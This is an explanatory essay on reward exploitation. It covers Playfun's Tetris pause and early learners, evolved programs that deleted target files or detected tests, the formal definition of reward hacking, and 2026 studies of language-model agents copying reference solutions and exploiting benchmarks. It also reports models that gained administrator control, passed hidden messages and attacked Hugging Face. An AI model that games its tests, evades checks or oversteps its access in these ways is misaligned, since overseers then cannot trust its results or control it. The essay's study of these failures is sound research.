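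Completing lines earns far more, from 40 points for one line to 1,200 for four at once on the lowest level. But an ordering only determines which of two memories ranks higher, not by how much. In the simplest scoring rule that Murphy describes, Playfun adds up the weights of the orderings that rank the new memory above the old one. A gain of 1 point can then count as much as a gain of 1,200.

Playfun's search was also poorly suited to completing lines. At the game's slowest speed, a piece falls one row every 48 frames and takes about 900 frames to reach the bottom of an empty well, but Playfun's longest stored future was 800 frames. With Down held, a piece falls one row every two frames and lands in about 40. If the run was at the slowest speed, the first pieces would have landed only in futures that included pressing Down for part of the fall. Completing a row on an empty floor takes at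 least three pieces in the right columns, which random button sequences seldom achieve.

### How a pause could outrank playing on

Playfun could pause only because the Start button was among its recorded button sequences. Learnfun ignores everything up to the first button press, but Murphy notes that Bubble Bobble, another game he tried, takes two presses of Start to begin, so the second one got into the sequences. He infers from Playfun's wandering through the menus that the same happened in Tetris. Start leads through the menus at the beginning and pauses the game later, but the recorded sequences don't show when to use them.

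The orderings also seem to have included frame counters, since some orderings rose perfectly smoothly throughout the recording. If a counter keeps running while the game is paused, the pause would count as slow progress.

The last part of the explanation is that many of the futures run past the end of the game when the stack is high, because a piece lands after falling only a row or two. Murphy thinks this is why Playfun's play improved a little as the well filled up.

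As an invented example, suppose there are only two orderings, one based on a frame counter with a weight of 0.4 and one based on the score with a weight of 0.6. A future's total is the weight of the orderings that rise minus the weight of those that fall. The next piece will end the game, which resets the score to 0.

| Continuation | Frame counter | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory now | 100 | 70 | |
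| Drop the piece | 160 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |
| Move it left, then drop it | 160 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pause, then resume | 160 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pause and stay paused | 160 | 70 | 0.4 |

The counter rises by the same amount in every row, so staying paused wins only because the other continuations lose score. One piece earlier, there might still have been room to drop a piece and gain 5 points. Both orderings would then have risen, for a total of 1.0, and playing on would have beaten pausing. This would explain why Playfun paused only at the last moment.

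Playfun kept the game paused because it rates its next move only by the futures that turn out well. During a pause, only Start has an effect, so any future without Start leaves the game unchanged. A few such futures would be enough to keep the game paused, even if all the others resumed it and lost.

The paper does not establish all of these steps for Tetris:

| Step | Evidence from the Tetris run |
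|---|---|
| Start was among the button sequences | Playfun went in and out of the menus, and it paused |
| Placing pieces raised some orderings | Murphy's reading of the graph |
| Some orderings were frame counters | Smooth curves in the same graph |
| Counters kept rising during the pause | None; he suggests this for Bubble Bobble |
| The futures reached the end of the game | His explanation for the slight improvement in play |
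| Losing lowered the orderings | None reported |
| Every way of playing on scored worse | None reported |

Recording the memory and the score of each future during the pause would settle the last four. Data Crystal lists a frame counter for Tetris but doesn't specify whether it runs while the game is paused.

The position may not have been lost. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* states that the game ends when the next piece has no room to appear. *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained* gives a more exact rule: a piece may overlap existing blocks when it appears and still move clear of them, and the game ends only if the piece locks while overlapping. Playfun might therefore have had a way to keep playing that was not in any of its 40 futures.

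If Playfun could not have saved the game, the pause did little harm, because the game would otherwise have ended one piece later, still with no completed lines. The careless stacking had already ruined the game. If that stacking raised the orderings, as Murphy supposed, it was a more damaging example of reward exploitation than the pause.

### Pausing to search in Bubble Bobble

In Bubble Bobble, a dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. Once Bub was on his last life, Playfun began to pause whenever the situation looked bad. Murphy shows one pause of about a thousand frames, after which Playfun resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

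Playfun kept searching while the game was paused. Every ten frames used up the first ten frames of each stored future, and Playfun kept adding random new presses at the end. No future is longer than 800 frames, so by the end of the pause Playfun had used up or thrown away every press it had stored at the start. The pause also changed the timing of the remaining presses relative to the game, because a jump planned for two seconds later came closer while the monsters stood still.

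Murphy thought the paused states probably counted as modest progress, since the position in the music kept advancing. So the score may have favoured pausing in Bubble Bobble for the same poor reason as in Tetris. But in Bubble Bobble the pause gave the program time to find a better plan, which it then carried out. Murphy's own recording had stopped at the beginning of level 4, but the run reached level 5. He ended the run there, partly because Playfun was pausing so much.

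The same search would have continued during the Tetris pause, but either it failed to find a better option than staying paused or none existed. Well-timed jumps and bubbles can rescue Bub from a bad position, but a Tetris stack that reaches the top of the well leaves far fewer options.

### Waiting without a pause

The "press no buttons" takeover happened while the game was running, and Murphy attributed it to values that rise with time. It is the best evidence that counters could dominate the search.

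His remedy of keeping the futures varied helps while the game is running, because different buttons lead to different results. In a paused game, moving left, rotating and pressing nothing all have the same effect. Even varied futures can therefore have the same effect as waiting, unless some of them include pressing Start.

Counters also interfered with backtracking, which might otherwise have cut the pause. Murphy points out that if an ordering includes a frame counter or the music position, a shorter run always scores lower than an otherwise equivalent longer one.

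### Deaths as shortcuts

Early in Bubble Bobble, Playfun wasted Bub's lives, though it played carefully on his last one. Murphy explains that when a character reappears soon after dying, death just looks like a fast way to reach the corner where he restarts. Murphy saw this in several games and suspected something similar when Mario jumped into the pit at the start of World 1-3.

The orderings were the same throughout, but the consequences of dying had changed. With lives to spare, a future that included a death continued from the corner, perhaps with the score intact. On the last life, a death would have ended the game. Tetris has no spare lives, so the first loss is final. Playfun judged futures only by how the memory compared some seconds later, so it could throw lives away in one game and pause to avoid a loss in another without any general rule about losing.

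### What would have prevented the pause

Removing Start from the button sequences would probably have prevented the pause, but in Tetris this would only have let the game end. Someone would also have had to take the game through its menus by hand, or restore the button whenever a menu appeared. The ban might also have failed, because Playfun sometimes swaps opposite buttons and treats Start and Select as a pair, so a recorded press of Select could have turned into Start. In Bubble Bobble, Playfun would have lost its useful pauses. Murphy found the button annoying but did not feel good about banning it.

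Instead, he suggested letting Playfun skip a turn, so that it could look for new futures without pausing. This would keep the benefit seen in Bubble Bobble. The number of skips would need a limit, because in a hopeless Tetris position Playfun could otherwise skip every turn, and the game would stand still just as it did with the pause.

Excluding frame counters would remove the false progress, but a general program first has to recognize them. One method would be to run the game with no buttons pressed and discard every byte that goes up. In Tetris, pieces fall without input, so this method would also discard the count of pieces, which might be an improvement. In a game where the screen scrolls by itself, it could discard the best measure of progress.

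Even without the counters, resuming would not score better than staying paused. In the invented example, staying paused would score 0 and every other continuation would score −0.6. Playfun ignores bad futures when it rates a move, so all the moves might tie at 0, leaving the choice to the code's tie-breaking rule. But it does count losses when selecting which futures to keep, so the search would still favour the ones that stayed paused.

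A programmer could address the bad stacking by giving a large weight to the count of completed lines, which the game already keeps in memory. A paused game keeps its lines, though, so pausing would remain attractive whenever a loss was near. The search would also have to become good enough to complete lines. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes a program built for this one game, which searches for places where a piece can lock and rates them with a formula designed for Tetris. It plays beyond level 30 and reaches the maximum score, but it isn't general, since neither the search nor the formula would be of any use in Super Mario Bros.

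Another option would be to give Learnfun a recording of a loss. Murphy mentions this as a way to work out how far ahead Playfun needs to look, but rejects it because it would complicate the learning. The recording could also teach the program which values fall when a game ends. In Tetris, that might make the pause more likely, because losing would then score even lower compared with staying paused.

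More backtracking might have helped most with the cause of the trouble. Playfun usually went back several hundred frames, so once the pause had lasted longer than that, each backtracking attempt began with the game already paused. Murphy wanted the program to keep going back farther when it had few good options left, until it found a better future. In Tetris, this could have undone some of the bad stacking. It would have taken much more computing time, and the program would still have used the same orderings to choose among the new routes.

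### Later retellings

Murphy gave Playfun no rule against losing and no signal for the end of a game. If it avoided the loss, it did so because the memory after losing ranked lower than the memory during a pause. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a well-known list of such cases, says the program paused "indefinitely to avoid losing", and the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* uses almost the same words. This usual summary describes the effect fairly but is misleading about the cause.

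Murphy did not tell Playfun where the score was or that it mattered, although Kotaku reported that he used high scores to teach programs to play. The values that Learnfun picked out may or may not have included the score. Playfun's search could have found the pause during a single game. Kotaku wrote that the program paused "to prevent itself from ever losing", but Playfun had not learned over many games of Tetris that pausing prevents a loss.

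Cracked's version of the *Tetris* story goes further, claiming that the program realized the game wanted players to stack blocks and concluded that it was best to give up. Playfun has no representation of a game's goal, and it did not give up, because it kept searching while the game was paused. Murphy encouraged this kind of reading by ending his account with "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer reaches that conclusion about nuclear war.

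In many versions, the game also stays paused forever. Playfun runs until someone stops it and saves its button presses to a file, so "forever" can only mean until the end of the recorded run. Murphy does not say how long that was. At about 1,000 frames per hour, even a ten-minute pause would have taken a day and a half to compute.

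## Whether the problem belongs to all learning methods or only to these programs

The Tetris pause, the bicycle's circles and Eurisko's self-crediting rule all appear in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna began in 2018. Specification gaming is another name for reward exploitation. Six of the 62 entries come from these three programs. Most of the others come from simulated evolution or deep learning, and people usually cite the list to show that the problem is not limited to one kind of program.

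*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes reward exploitation to mistakes in specifying the task, not to flaws in the learning algorithm. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) treats some of the same examples as the start of a progression that now includes language models cheating on tests.

### From three cases to a general claim

Each program raised the score that guided it, but that score could rise without serving its intended purpose. The program's own search found ways to exploit this without anyone directing it to them, and none of the programs needed a deep network. A score and a search are therefore enough to cause the problem, so any method that combines them can fail in the same way.

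Some of the listed examples are less certain than they appear. The bicycle agent had probably not found the best policy even for the reward it was given, Murphy never published the scores behind the Tetris pause, and the Eurisko story depends on Lenat's own account.

The bicycle case did not need deep learning, but it would be wrong to say that it involved no neural network. Randløv explained the learning method as a way to train an artificial neural network before describing the bicycle learner, and Weyrer and colleagues describe the 1998 learner as having two networks. In Randløv's account, eligibility traces update the weights of a network, which determine the value of each action. But such a network can be very simple. If it has one input for each combination of intervals, and only one input is active at a time, each weight is just one entry in a table of estimates. The network has no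 hidden layers, and changing one weight does not affect the other estimates.

One sound case outside deep learning is enough to show that deep networks are not the only systems that exploit their scores. Further cases could not prove that all learning methods do this, however many there were, and three cases don't show how often it happens.

### Evolved creatures and programs

Simulated evolution is a useful test of how far the problem extends because it works very differently from the bicycle learner. An evolutionary algorithm breeds from the candidates that score best on a "fitness function", without needing to estimate future rewards or assign credit to individual actions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about such systems from the researchers who built them.

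In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over fast enough to score well. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Correcting the scoring rule once is not always enough to prevent exploitation. Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that could jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then changed the score to how far the block that had started lowest in each creature rose above the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. These creatures still did not jump, but they scored nearly ten times as well as before.

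GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them, and it scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. The tests for one sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate got a perfect score from then on. Like Eurisko's self-crediting rule, that candidate had changed a record that the score relied on.

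Lehman and colleagues sorted their stories into four groups, and only two are about faulty scores or exploited bugs. In the other two, evolution did better than the researchers had expected or produced something that resembled biology. At least 14 of the 62 entries in Krakovna's list credit their collection, so citing both does not double the evidence.

### The boat that circled

The best-known case from deep learning closely resembles the bicycle case. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a reinforcement learner that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean the learner had raced well.

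The learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

The boat is a clearer example of the problem than the bicycle, where poor learning was probably part of the cause. The boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so more training on the same score would not have pushed it toward finishing the race.

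Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. That description assumes a base reward for finishing the race, but OpenAI trained the learner on the game's own score, which included no such reward. To fix the problem, OpenAI would have had to add a reward for finishing as well as make the points potential-based.

Clark and Amodei suggested having a learner imitate people instead, since most people would try to finish the race. This avoids writing a reward by hand, but human play does not prevent reward exploitation if a program uses it only to infer a score, as Playfun did.

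The problem extends beyond reinforcement learning and evolution to supervised learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using labelled chest scans. The networks learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. That improved their score on familiar data, but they did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

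### Striking stories without a count

All these collections are selective. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna's list invites readers to submit examples through a form, and readers don't submit cases where a system learned what was intended. A widely used method will also produce more reported failures than a rarely used one, even if each run is less likely to go wrong.

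Selection also keeps many cases off any list. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers usually see an exploited score as an obstacle, so they fix the problem, run the experiment again and publish only the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers in their field are surprised, but surprise is not the same as exploitation, and a survey would still rely on memory.

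Some of the list's summaries are also wrong. The bicycle's entry says it circled the goal, but it circled its starting point. The entry for Eurisko's self-crediting rule calls it a "game-playing agent", apparently a confusion with the program's work on the war game. Another entry describes the winning fleet as stationary and defenceless, although most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured. These mistakes do not undermine the general claim, but they mean the 62 entries cannot all be counted as verified cases. The anecdotes from simulated evolution are more reliable because the original researchers supplied them.

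In controlled experiments, researchers at least count the runs that went well. For example, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's simple bonus for getting closer to a goal failed in all 20 runs. But they chose a kind of bonus that was already notorious, so even this result is not an estimate of how often designers' rewards fail.

### Whether these are just bugs

Some entries on Krakovna's list are malfunctions. In one, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, which caused a text generator to produce obscene text. The program learned well from a score its developers had never meant to give it, and correcting the sign solved the problem.

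Bugs in simulators are harder to classify. In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a ship. Solutions scored better when they put less force on the aircraft and the pilot. Some produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the landing was scored as perfectly gentle. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once.

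The overflow was an ordinary programming error. If people had written the braking software, they might never have triggered it, because nobody would have tried such enormous forces. The evolutionary search copied whatever scored well, so once one candidate had triggered the error, its descendants spread. A search for high scores is therefore much more likely than normal use to trigger this kind of bug.

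Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption about the simulator, rather than the bug itself, and that designers also make false assumptions about the physical world. Someone who builds a system to manage traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security holes. This is a good reply to the claim that exploitation happens only in simulators, but it gives no reason to expect the problem to be equally common everywhere, since a well-tested environment has fewer errors to exploit.

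### Whether exploitation is easy to notice and harmless

The three early cases did no damage, and the researchers found out what was happening. Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing. But these systems were small, and people were watching them closely. A list of known cases also cannot show that exploitation is usually noticed, because it leaves out any cases that nobody noticed.

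One of the evolution stories shows how a check can fail. Charles Ofria wanted to study simulated organisms without letting them evolve to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates began to rise anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop replicating when they received them.

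Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some passed the test and later replicated faster. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The organisms had evolved to pass the test without any intent to deceive, because it deleted those that replicated quickly during it and left the rest.

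Recent cases have been more harmful. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months in 2026. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. The company did not notice until the system crashed in early July. It closed the gaps and continued training, but days later the models found another way to communicate. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to gain an advantage on tests they were taking.

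Exploitation can also make a system's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

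### Collecting reward without wanting it

A further objection is that a system can collect reward without wanting it, which is true of the early programs. Randløv gives the example of an agent controlling a factory machine. The agent is indifferent to the temperature itself and responds to it only because very high temperatures have led to punishment. The learning method does not require the agent to care about the punishment either, since rewards and punishments only adjust the estimates the agent uses to choose actions. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle would therefore have kept circling if they had switched off both the reward and the learning.

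The argument that the problem is general requires only a process that keeps, repeats or strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not the system wants anything. But the early cases are not enough to predict that an AI system will try to seize control of its own reward. That prediction also needs evidence from systems that can represent their reward.

There is now some evidence of this kind about language models. Rogero describes a 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that fine-tuned the model o3 to hold particular assumptions about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When human instructions conflicted with the grader, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This evidence about o3 gives no reason to think that the bicycle learner wanted anything.

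### A formal definition of reward hacking

The stories do not settle whether scores can usually come apart from their purposes or whether these designers were just careless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the learner receives. Writing J for the expected return, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

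J(π′) > J(π) under the proxy, but J(π′) < J(π) under the true reward.

Switching from policy π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room:

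| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen |

In the last row, a small change in what the designer wants makes a safe proxy unsafe. The attic and bedroom together earn 2 under the proxy and the kitchen earns 1, but the true values are 2.5 for the attic and bedroom and 3 for the kitchen.

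The safe pairs are safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also act at random, the pair in the first row becomes hackable. One policy is to clean only the attic, half the time, which earns 0.5 under both rewards. Another is to clean the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time, which earns 0.4 under the proxy but 1.4 under the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

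The main theorem shows that if the learner can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The same holds if the learner is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness. Applying potential-based shaping to the true reward gives an unhackable proxy because shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

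The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two other policies for the whole run. If a pair of rewards is unhackable and each reward distinguishes between at least some policies, then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy has the same true return as a coin toss with a 30% chance of the best policy and a 70% chance of the worst, but the same proxy return as a toss with a 70% chance of the best. A toss with a 50% chance of the best would then have a higher true return than the third policy but a lower proxy return, so the pair would be hackable. Each policy's two percentages must therefore be equal, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof for ordinary policies, which choose afresh in each state.

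The result is different if the learner chooses from a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy with a different ranking then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had overlooked, which excludes some unusual sets of policies. The same paper extends the theory to learners that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. For these learners, too, a large set of policies nearly always contains two that the model ranks in the wrong order, but restricting them to a finite set does not guarantee a safe alternative.

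The theorem does not depend on how the learner searches, so it applies equally to a table of estimates, a deep network or an evolutionary algorithm, as long as the task can be described in terms of states, actions and rewards. It covers the bicycle task directly, but not Eurisko's ratings or Playfun's orderings, which do not have this form.

However, the theorem shows only that a gap exists, and a learner may never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only misranked policy is a very good one with a low proxy score, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean that optimizing a reasonable proxy has pushed the true reward below some threshold. This is closer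 to how people use the term. It also makes reward hacking depend on what the learner does, which takes experiments to find out.

### Early experiments with stronger learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran some of the first systematic experiments. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

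In five of the nine cases, optimizing the faulty reward lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In one example, cars had to merge onto a highway from a side road. The true objective included short journeys, but the faulty reward was for a high average speed. The smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. The larger networks stopped it on the side road, so traffic on the highway moved faster, but the stopped car made the average journey longer.

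Greater ability did not always lead to worse results. In one version of Riverraid, the program was rewarded for surviving as long as possible with as little shooting as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more. Pan and colleagues chose all nine rewards because they were faulty, so five out of nine does not show how often an ordinary reward fails.

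### Recent measurements in language models

Researchers can now count how often language models exploit a score when they have the chance. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data and asked them to write programs that made predictions from it. The agents could test their programs on public data as often as they liked. The study then scored the programs on hidden data.

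Each task contained a shortcut that worked only on the public data. In one, the same "entities", such as users or devices, appeared in both the training data and the public test. Each entity had its own random offset, so the value to predict was

y = learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

An agent could estimate an entity's offset by averaging that entity's known values. This improved its public score but did not help on the hidden data, which contained only new entities. In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of test items. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could do better than chance only by fitting its program to the public answers.

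Each agent ran 180 times, covering three tasks, three data set sizes and two versions of the instructions, with ten repeats of each combination. Two language models judged whether each final program exploited the shortcut, and 57.1% of their verdicts were that it did. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5% for the entities, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips.

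In half of the runs, the agents only had to improve the public score. Using what is known about an entity is a fairly ordinary way to make predictions in that case, and does not obviously defeat the purpose. In the other half, the instructions warned against such shortcuts. The rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% with the warning, and the second figure is better evidence of exploitation. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as exploitation.

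Unlike the bicycle learner, these agents were not trained on the public score during the experiment. They read that they should raise it and then worked out how, which makes them more like Playfun.

Other measurements cover newer models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a test. For a run to count as a violation, there had to be evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests agents on software problems, a common method was to find the reference solution in the stored history of the code. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one violation, among tasks that the agent passed:

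| Model | Tasks | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A model that stops copying a solution may fail the task, and the task then drops out of the count. This explains little of the fall in the violation rate between the two Fable models, because Fable 5 still had violations in 67% of the 36 tasks that both passed. However, the models did not all run under the same conditions, and Luo and colleagues do not establish why the rates fell. The results do show that a more capable model does not always exploit its tests more often.

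Other studies disagree about the effect of ability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests and kept a second set of tests hidden. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking. Some of the difference did come from reward hacking, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But a genuine attempt with undiscovered bugs would also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so part of the difference may come from poor programming.

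Ability can reduce or increase exploitation, because a more capable system finds both intended solutions and loopholes more easily. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly all the coding models it tested tried to exploit their tests, but rarely on easy problems and more often on hard ones. The task also has to contain a loophole. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated in any run on a set of mathematics competition problems, while on another benchmark an automatic check flagged most of the runs.
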